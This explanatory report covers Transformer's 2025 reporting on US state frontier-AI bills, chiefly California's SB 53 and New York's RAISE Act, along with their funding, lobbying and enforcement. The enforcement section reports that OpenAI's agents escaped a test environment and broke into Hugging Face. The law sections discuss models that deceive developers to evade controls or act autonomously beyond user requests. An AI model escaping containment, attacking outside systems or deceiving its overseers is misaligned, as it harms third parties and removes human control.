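# Transformer's coverage of state frontier AI bills in 2025

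## What Transformer is, and why states were writing AI safety bills

Transformer is a newsletter and news site about AI policy. Shakeel Hashim edits it from London, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains and funds reporters, publishes it. In 2025 it covered US state bills that would regulate the companies building the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act became law, while bills in Michigan, Illinois and Massachusetts did not pass that year. Much of the debate over them goes back to SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

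### From private digest to newsroom

For about a year, Hashim sent a private weekly summary of AI news to hundreds of people who worked in the field, including some in government, universities and nonprofits. In 2024 he opened it to everyone. In his launch post for Transformer, he called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated", like *The Economist*, where he had once worked. He wrote that AI is a very big deal, that it needs regulation, and that the powers at play in it need more scrutiny. Four articles came out with the launch, including one about Meta's AI lobbyists.

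Lobbying remained a main subject. In *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, a podcast interview with Filan, Hashim said he had reported a good deal on SB 1047 and the campaigns against it. He and the journalist Garrison Lovely had written about what he called "very misleading claims" by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. He therefore came to the 2025 bills with sources, background and a settled view of how opponents had fought SB 1047.

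At that stage Transformer was close to a one-man operation. Every archived issue of its *Weekly Briefing* from October 2024 to mid-January 2025 carries Hashim's byline alone. The 10 January issue was headed "Scott Wiener gears up for round 2", a reference to the state senator who wrote SB 1047. Transformer relaunched in September 2025, when Hashim announced that it would become a team of reporters and editors. Jasper Jackson joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. Celia Ford, who had written for Vox and Wired, became the San Francisco Bay Area reporter, and her first article covered the fight over SB 53. Jamie Condliffe took on a new section of opinion pieces by outside authors. Transformer (2026) reported more than 11,000 subscribers and a newsroom of four by April 2026.

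Transformer publishes in two main formats. The weekly briefing is meant to cover everything of note in AI quickly. Most items get a sentence and a link, and the bigger stories get a few paragraphs of analysis. *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, an issue from September 2025, opens with Hashim's signed assessment of a federal bill, followed by shorter items under the heading "Also notable". Reported features each cover a single subject and rely more on the writer's own interviews and documents. Freelancers write some of them. The two formats carry different weight as evidence, because a briefing often repeats what another outlet found. In the SANDBOX issue, for example, the judgment that Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law that year came from Bloomberg.

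Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* puts conversations with sources on the record by default. A source and a reporter can agree beforehand to speak "on background" or off the record. Transformer may quote a person on background under an agreed description, such as "a former OpenAI employee", but may use off-the-record information only if it can get it elsewhere. It keeps sources anonymous when it sees good reason, such as fear of retaliation from an employer, and does not describe a company's press officer as "a source familiar". Reporters do not send drafts to the people they quote. Before publishing criticism of a person or company, they must put the claims to the subject and offer a chance to respond. Corrections include a note of what changed and when, and Transformer also corrects significant errors in emailed newsletters in a later edition.

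Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, but reporters must disclose only romantic and financial ties, so they need not mention a friendship with an advocate or a lobbyist. The document is dated 8 September 2025 but uses a name that Transformer's main funder adopted only in November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site. Someone has edited it since, so the wording in force during the SB 53 fight may have been slightly different.

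### Views, money and the bills' sponsors

Transformer states on its About page that it believes there is "a non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, meaning tools with unprecedented capabilities that would radically reshape society. It also believes that such technology could pose society-wide risks, but does not claim to know how likely either the technology or the risks are, or when they might arrive. This position does not amount to endorsing any particular bill, but it makes bills about catastrophic risk a natural subject for the site.

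Hashim was head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation in a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money into AI safety. He also used to advise many AI safety organisations on communications. He disclosed both roles in the 2024 launch post, along with the funding behind his position at Tarbell, and conceded that "the potential for bias is there". He now runs Transformer and sits on Tarbell's leadership team.

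Most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it, and most of the money it gives away has come from their fortune, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Transformer says its funders have no part in choosing its stories and do not review or influence their content, and it promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on one of them. The SANDBOX briefing includes such a disclosure about the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that gives money to Tarbell.

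The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* is the sharpest published criticism of these arrangements. It reviewed articles by reporters whom Tarbell pays to work at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News, and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that Tarbell keeps strict editorial independence from its donors. The review covered Tarbell's fellows, not Transformer's own staff, and based its criticism on their choice of topics. It cited no instance of a donor changing a story. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised political action committees from its own funders' circles for hiding their donors. This is some evidence of independence, since a mouthpiece for the funders would have had no reason to publish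 it, but one article proves little about independence in general.

It is harder to establish whether the same funders are behind the state bills. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that formally backs it and often helps write it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, an advocacy group that began as a student movement; the Secure AI Project; and Economic Security California Action. Encode also sponsored the RAISE Act.

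Encode's *Donate* page lists several foundations but not Coefficient Giving, though the list is not exhaustive. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, as the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported. His past job there does not show that Open Philanthropy funds the project, and the article identifies no grant. The best available record for Economic Security California Action is the Economic Security Project's *Funding Disclosure* (2022), which does not mention Open Philanthropy. That list is old and comes from the parent charity, not the Californian campaigning arm.

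The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to Transformer's publisher and two of SB 53's three sponsors: $783,000 to the Tarbell Center, $516,000 to Encode and $383,000 to the Secure AI Project. Some recommendations in that round may never have become payments, and $200,000 of Tarbell's depended on matching gifts from others. The Future of Life Institute is also listed as a funder of both Tarbell and Encode. A common link to Coefficient Giving remains unproven.

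### SB 1047 and the veto

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used training resources as a stand-in. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) at a cost of more than $100 million. The 2025 bills shifted from individual models towards "large developers", companies big enough to be subject to a bill's main duties. SB 53 eventually measured size by annual revenue, while the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed used spending on training.

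Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), describes it as the first state or national bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. The bill's supporters feared that AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount dangerous cyberattacks, and argued that California should act if Congress would not.

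The bill would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol and build in the means for a full shutdown before starting to train a model, according to the official summary reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *California's SB 1047 AI safety law awaits Gov Newsom approval* (2024). Developers would then have faced annual audits and had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the work, and cloud computing companies would have had to monitor customers who were training large models.

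Developers would also have been liable if their models caused or materially enabled "critical harms". According to the law firm Pillsbury (2024), the state attorney general could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

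Opponents objected to several of these provisions. People who release open models worried about the shutdown rule, because anyone can download such models and run them beyond the developer's reach. Critics of cloud monitoring feared surveillance and the passing of business information between competitors. Others objected to the fixed computing threshold, which could in time cover routine models while missing small, efficiently trained ones with dangerous abilities.

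The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He began his message, the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a "false sense of security" about how well the technology was controlled, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He also objected that the bill ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

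Taken at face value, the governor's reasons call for a law on how people use AI, in hospitals or power grids for example, regardless of the model's size. The main bills of 2025 addressed the industry's complaint more fully than the governor's. They still covered developers based on computing power or spending, but they dropped liability, the provision that had exposed companies to the greatest legal risk.

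### Liability and transparency

A liability bill makes a developer legally responsible for harm its model causes, while a transparency bill makes it disclose what it is doing about the risk. Suppose someone uses a frontier model to build a weapon that kills more than a hundred people. Under a liability law, the developer can be sued over the deaths, and a court has to decide whether the model caused or materially enabled them. Under a transparency law, the court decides whether the developer published the required information and reported the incident on time. A developer that had done both would owe nothing under that law, although the victims' families could still try suing for ordinary negligence.

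The case for liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm even where no regulator knows which precautions work, but the exposure is hard to predict and may depend on what strangers do. Transparency is much less of a burden on developers, partly because the leading ones already publish some of the material. Their "preparedness" or "responsible scaling" policies describe the risks a model might pose and the steps the company plans to take. The bills use various names for these documents, which this report calls "safety frameworks". Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that company practice was inconsistent and that no law required publication. A transparency law requires companies to publish a framework but doesn't stop them from writing a weak one.

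Few bills take only one approach. SB 1047 included both disclosure duties and a liability clause, and the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Several bills also include a duty to report safety incidents to the state, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), though each bill defines these incidents differently. Several also include third-party audits, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

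### The federal moratorium

In June 2025, while states worked on these bills, the Senate was considering a budget bill with a moratorium that would have blocked state AI legislation for a decade. The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal act overrides or forbids state laws on a subject. Its supporters feared a patchwork of conflicting state rules. AI companies had pressed lawmakers for the ban, Drew reported in *Two State AI Laws to Watch*, published by the technology news site The Information. Encode organised five open letters against it in a month.

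In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium, which would have applied to state AI laws of every kind for ten years. Because the ban was so broad, the margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The vote left states free to continue, and within days Wiener proposed new provisions for SB 53.

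## California's SB 53: from placeholder to law

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The first text only declared an intention to "establish safeguards for the development of AI frontier models", as Hashim reported in Transformer's briefing of 10 January. It also left room for the findings of a working group that Newsom had set up after the veto.

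The working group published its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted developers to disclose their models' risks and how they address them, because developers know the most about both. They drew a parallel with tobacco firms, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. They also recommended mandatory incident reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users, and stressed independent evaluation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators.

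By then the Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). That vote is weak evidence of support for the eventual law, because Wiener added the most contested provisions six weeks later.

### The July rewrite

Wiener's early July amendments turned SB 53 into a transparency bill. Encode AI (2025), one of its sponsors, welcomed them as a way to put the working group's recommendations into law. Transformer covered them briefly in *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, a weekly briefing that led on the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, and described the bill as "an even lighter touch version" of that code. Developers would publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report the most serious incidents to the state attorney general. The definition of a large developer that Transformer quoted depended only on computing power, with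 a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations to train a single model. Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, had already opposed the bill.

The briefing did not mention that the bill had no liability clause. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that Wiener stressed this point when he announced the amendments on social media. The July bill included independent audits, but only from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

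### Cuts before the final votes

In Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September, Celia Ford noted that SB 53 left out liability. She reported that legislators had dropped the audits a week earlier and had raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. In its analysis for a hearing on 11 September, the committee confirmed both changes, listed eleven more, and attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns".

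These are the main differences between the July bill and the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

| Provision | July bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Contractors who report risks | Protected | Not protected by SB 53 |
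| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | Over 100 | Over 50 |
| Where developers report safety incidents | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |

The lower casualty figure is the only change in the table that made the bill broader. Ford did not mention the tenfold cut in the maximum penalty. She described contractors as protected and expected the Attorney General's office to piece together incident reports, but the final law does not protect contractors or give the office that job. The Assembly amended the bill again on 5 September, so her account may have been accurate when she wrote it.

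Ford also wrote that the revenue threshold exempted all but the largest companies, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is nearly right, but under the final law any developer above the training threshold, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about safety incidents. The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model and didn't report an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

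### What the law requires

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators and the risks of models the company uses internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard for the precautions.

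The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
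- evade the control of its developer or user.

The 10²⁶ threshold covers the computing power used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning. A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the model card that many companies already issue. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify what they remove as far as they safely can.

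Developers have 15 days from discovering a safety incident to report it, rather than the 72 hours proposed in SB 1047. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only when a catastrophic risk has materialised. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

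The new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

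A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it misleads the public or fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

### The opponents' case and Anthropic's support

Companies fought SB 53 more quietly than they had fought SB 1047. Ford reported, without naming her sources, that they mostly complained in Wiener's office rather than in newspaper columns. They argued that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws.

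The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet went on record in a joint letter to the committee, opposing the bill unless legislators amended it. They raised concerns about paperwork and trade secrets, but their first objection, which Ford did not report, was that the bill selected companies by size when it should have selected models by risk. They cited DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, as proof that small developers can build powerful models, and quoted the working group's view that developer-level thresholds "seem to be generally undesirable". Ford had presented the focus on companies as an answer to critics of SB 1047.

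This was the trade groups' best argument, since the governor's own experts had made it. The legislature conceded part of it in the law's findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the definitions every year.

Some of the letter's other points are weaker. The groups complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine, but that is the maximum, and the penalty depends on severity. They argued that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law lets developers amend their reports later. They also asked for, but did not get, 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. Their fear that hackers could steal risk summaries from the state is harder to answer. The law requires the Office of Emergency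 Services to restrict access, and the risk depends largely on how well it does so.

On 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Ford called this a free pass to ignore the state's rules. She quoted the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who suspected that OpenAI simply wanted fewer bills. A company with similar duties in several places has a fair reason to want one set of paperwork, but by Ford's account the EU code does not require companies to publish their frameworks in full, so signing it would not have replaced SB 53's main requirement.

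The final law makes a much smaller concession. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard in place of SB 53's incident-reporting rules, if that standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. Foreign codes do not qualify, and companies must still publish a framework.

OpenAI was also in a legal fight with some of the bill's supporters. It had subpoenaed critics including Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and had targeted the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group. Transformer's early September weekly briefing, *SB 53 might actually pass*, reported this, citing the San Francisco Standard. OpenAI suspected a campaign by billionaires and accused the Midas Project of taking money from Elon Musk, who was suing the company. Calvin replied that OpenAI could not believe Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. Transformer linked the subpoenas to the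 Musk case and did not claim they were about SB 53. Both the briefing and the feature quoted Calvin on the bill without mentioning that Encode was one of its sponsors.

Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It preferred federal rules but wrote that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It favoured disclosure over the technical mandates in SB 1047, and warned that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill, because it already published a safety framework and detailed model reports. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic while holding its rivals to the same practice.

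### Passage and Ball's forecast

Transformer first reported in both of its September articles that SB 53 had cleared the Assembly, then corrected them on 5 September and said it expected a vote the following week. The privacy committee heard the bill again on 11 September because legislators had changed it so much on the Assembly floor, its chair explained at the hearing (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 votes to 7. The Senate, which had voted unanimously for the bill in May, accepted the Assembly's version on 13 September by 29 votes to 8.

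A search found no Transformer report on these votes or on the signing, though one may well exist. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. He said it balanced public protection with the industry's growth, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The working group's leaders gave a measured endorsement of the bill, which no longer required audits, writing that it "moves us towards" their principle of "trust but verify".

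Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had recently left his post as a White House AI adviser, told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September. Newsom signed it on September 29. The deadline made Ball's forecast harder to meet, since by Transformer's account Newsom could have waited until mid-October, though a single result can't show whether 75% was the right figure. Ball doubted that the bill would ease ordinary Americans' worries about AI but thought it might still be worth doing.

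### Enforcement since January 2026

Ford wrote that with the audits gone, catching a company that broke its own framework "would depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". The first prominent accusation under the law came from an outside watchdog, the Midas Project, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

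OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that, at this rating, the framework called for protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that its tests suggested it could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

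The Midas Project made its case without an insider by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company had published about the model. Ford therefore overstated how much enforcement would depend on whistleblowers. But outsiders could not determine whether the model had the autonomy in question, because that depended largely on OpenAI's own tests and judgement. An audit or a whistleblower would have helped answer that question. Whistleblower reports are confidential and the Attorney General's first annual summary is not due until 2027, so it is too early to count whistleblowers.

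The biggest enforcement case so far also began outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The state served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

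The complaint's caption names California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows claims over breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part. The older laws may have been more useful to Attorney General Rob Bonta, who wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 provides only for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The break-in is also a poor fit for SB 53's definition of a safety incident. An attack that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and shown a materially greater catastrophic risk.

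Ford's prediction about lawsuits has held up better. She argued that courts could use published frameworks to decide what counts as reasonable care. The California Attorney General's Office now alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, so a company's statements about safety are already being used as evidence against it. But the suit differs from the negligence claims Ford had in mind, and OpenAI was publishing a framework before SB 53 required one. Companies may also respond by writing vaguer frameworks, since the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on how to read a few ambiguous words.

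## New York's RAISE Act: the lobbying and the governor's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's final votes on SB 53. Its sponsors were two Democrats, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. According to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul did not formally receive the bill until December. The delay gave the bill's opponents six months to lobby her.

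### The bill that passed in June

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. Only each model's final training run counted towards these sums, so a company could leave out failed runs and early experiments.

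Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write, implement and publish a safety framework, with redactions allowed in the published version. The framework had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm" if they worked. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and ask a court to order a company to comply.

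The most demanding clause barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described the ban as applying when a company's own tests found such a risk, and Bores described it the same way, but the text had no such condition. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's tests had found nothing, so the clause was stricter than Transformer's account, and companies would have found it harder to predict how it would be applied.

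By June the sponsors had already made substantial concessions. The New York State Senate's first version, from March, required an annual third-party audit and protected employees and contractors who reported serious risks. It also set maximum fines for a first violation at 5% of a developer's spending on computing power for its frontier models, and at 15% for later violations. The flat maximums that replaced these percentages were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on that computing power.

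According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores asked four things of AI labs in his original memo: to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Two of these were removed before the legislature voted. Bores's office said that New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

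### Bores's argument and the objections

Bores had worked at the data company Palantir and at start-ups, and has a master's degree in machine learning. He told Transformer that he wrote the bill because AI companies had not lived up to the spirit of the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023. In an opinion piece for Transformer, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, he blamed competition. If one company tests a model for six months while a rival tests for three and launches first, the careful company loses market share and cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one. He argued that a legal minimum would stop this by letting companies take care without losing market share to less careful rivals.

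Bores's precedent was cybersecurity. New York imposed security rules on financial institutions in 2017 and on any business holding New Yorkers' private data in 2019. Companies must run a security programme and report breaches, and the attorney general has won settlements from those that fell short. Wall Street did not leave, so the comparison is a fair answer to the claim that regulation drives companies away, especially as the RAISE Act covered any model deployed or operating in New York, wherever its developer was based. The comparison is weaker on what the minimum should be, because security specialists can judge whether a precaution is reasonable from long experience of data breaches, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes. Bores's argument also depends on the law setting a real minimum. A company that only has to publish its testing plans can still publish shorter ones,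 so the release ban was the part of the bill that fitted his case best.

Within days, the Chamber of Progress, which also opposed SB 53, asked Hochul to veto the bill. It claimed that the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI start-ups and that legislators had rushed it. Transformer reported this in a June weekly briefing, *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, and replied that the bill applied only to companies that had spent over $100 million on training, and that Transformer had first covered it in January. Both replies are sound. In a later letter to the governor, the Chamber complained more broadly that the bill lacked a clear policy rationale and any urgency.

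Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made stronger objections. He thought some key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". The definition of a safety incident supports his first point. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. AI agents often take steps that nobody specifically asked for, and a developer would have had 72 hours to report any that qualified. The spending threshold would have exempted nearly all smaller companies, but a $10 million fine would hurt a young company just above the threshold far more than it would hurt Google. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", a common difficulty in law.

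### Following the money

Bores said he had sent the leading AI companies an early draft in autumn 2024 and a second one that December. Some replied with substantive comments. He said others, in particular Californian venture capital groups, chose not to comment and later spent money to defeat the bill.

Transformer's October investigation covered one such campaign, by the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. New York's lobbying disclosures showed that the network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms that year. One firm, J Strategies, offered "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. In advertising records, Transformer found almost $60,000 of Google ads against the RAISE Act, shown more than 6 million times since late June. On Facebook,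 the network had spent between $57,000 and almost $70,000 from the start of June to early August, on ads shown about 2 million times. Some of these gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. The network also advertised on X, which does not publish spending figures. The network did not answer Transformer's requests for comment.

Transformer reported total spending of "at least $300,000" against AI regulation in the state. The separate figures add up to more than $350,000, but the cautious total was sensible because a contract's value is not the same as money already paid, and some of the advertising concerned other New York bills.

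Spending records like these can show who paid for a campaign, roughly how much it cost, when it ran and what message it carried, but not whether it worked. Six million showings of an ad may have reached far fewer people, who each saw it repeatedly, and a lobbying contract does not show what anyone said to the governor's staff or whether they listened. A lobbyist's wording in an official draft would be better evidence of influence. The wording that appeared in December came from Californian law. AI companies had been asking for a closer match with that law, but nothing in the records connects their request to the American Innovators Network's money.

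By then, a much richer group, Leading the Future, had joined in. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against big tech companies, responded to that news on 17 November. In the second week of December, Leading the Future released an ad attacking the RAISE Act for creating "a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

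The primary was six months away, but Hochul had only days left to decide on the bill. Transformer suggested that the ad might have been meant for her as well as for voters. It also quoted an anonymous source's guess about her motives, a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared her. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said donations had no effect on government decisions.

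The election did not show how much the money mattered. During the campaign, Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* compared polls from super PACs on both sides, found starkly different results, and concluded that the effect of $2.55 million in spending was still very unclear. On 23 June 2026, Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Across all the 2026 elections to that point, groups favouring stronger safeguards had outspent those favouring lighter rules by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Transformer's count of federal filings, cited by Fortune (2026).

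### The governor's proposal

New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments" to a bill instead of signing it as it stands or vetoing it. The legislature's leaders and the bill's sponsors agree to these changes in return for the governor's signature. The governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then enacts the changes in a second one. The changes can be technical corrections or can replace most of the text. Transformer had reported in October that insiders thought a veto unlikely but feared that Hochul would weaken the bill.

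In December the freelance journalist Issie Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, a Transformer exclusive, that Hochul wanted to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's, with minimal changes. Lapowsky relied on two anonymous sources who had reviewed the governor's marked-up draft, one of whom summed up its message to legislators as "Take it or leave it." The sources also said the draft went further than Tech:NYC, the city's tech lobbying group, had requested. The group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. Tech:NYC declined to comment. Devoe would not discuss the details but did not deny the story. She said New York was leading with "common-sense laws" in the absence of federal action.

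Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* soon confirmed the account through people who had seen the document, and credited Transformer with reporting it first. Axios did not name its sources, who may have been the same people Transformer relied on. After the signing, City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gave firmer support. It also described the opening proposal as nearly verbatim SB 53, and it interviewed both sponsors on the record. Lapowsky's main finding is therefore secure, but her two sources' opinions need more care because both sources plainly preferred the legislature's bill.

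The table compares the three versions. The middle column relies on press accounts of the governor's draft.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Annual revenue over $500 million | Annual revenue over $500 million |
| Release ban | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
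| Incident trigger | Critical harm, or an event showing an increased risk of it | SB 53's narrower definition | SB 53's narrower definition |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | Not covered | Not covered |

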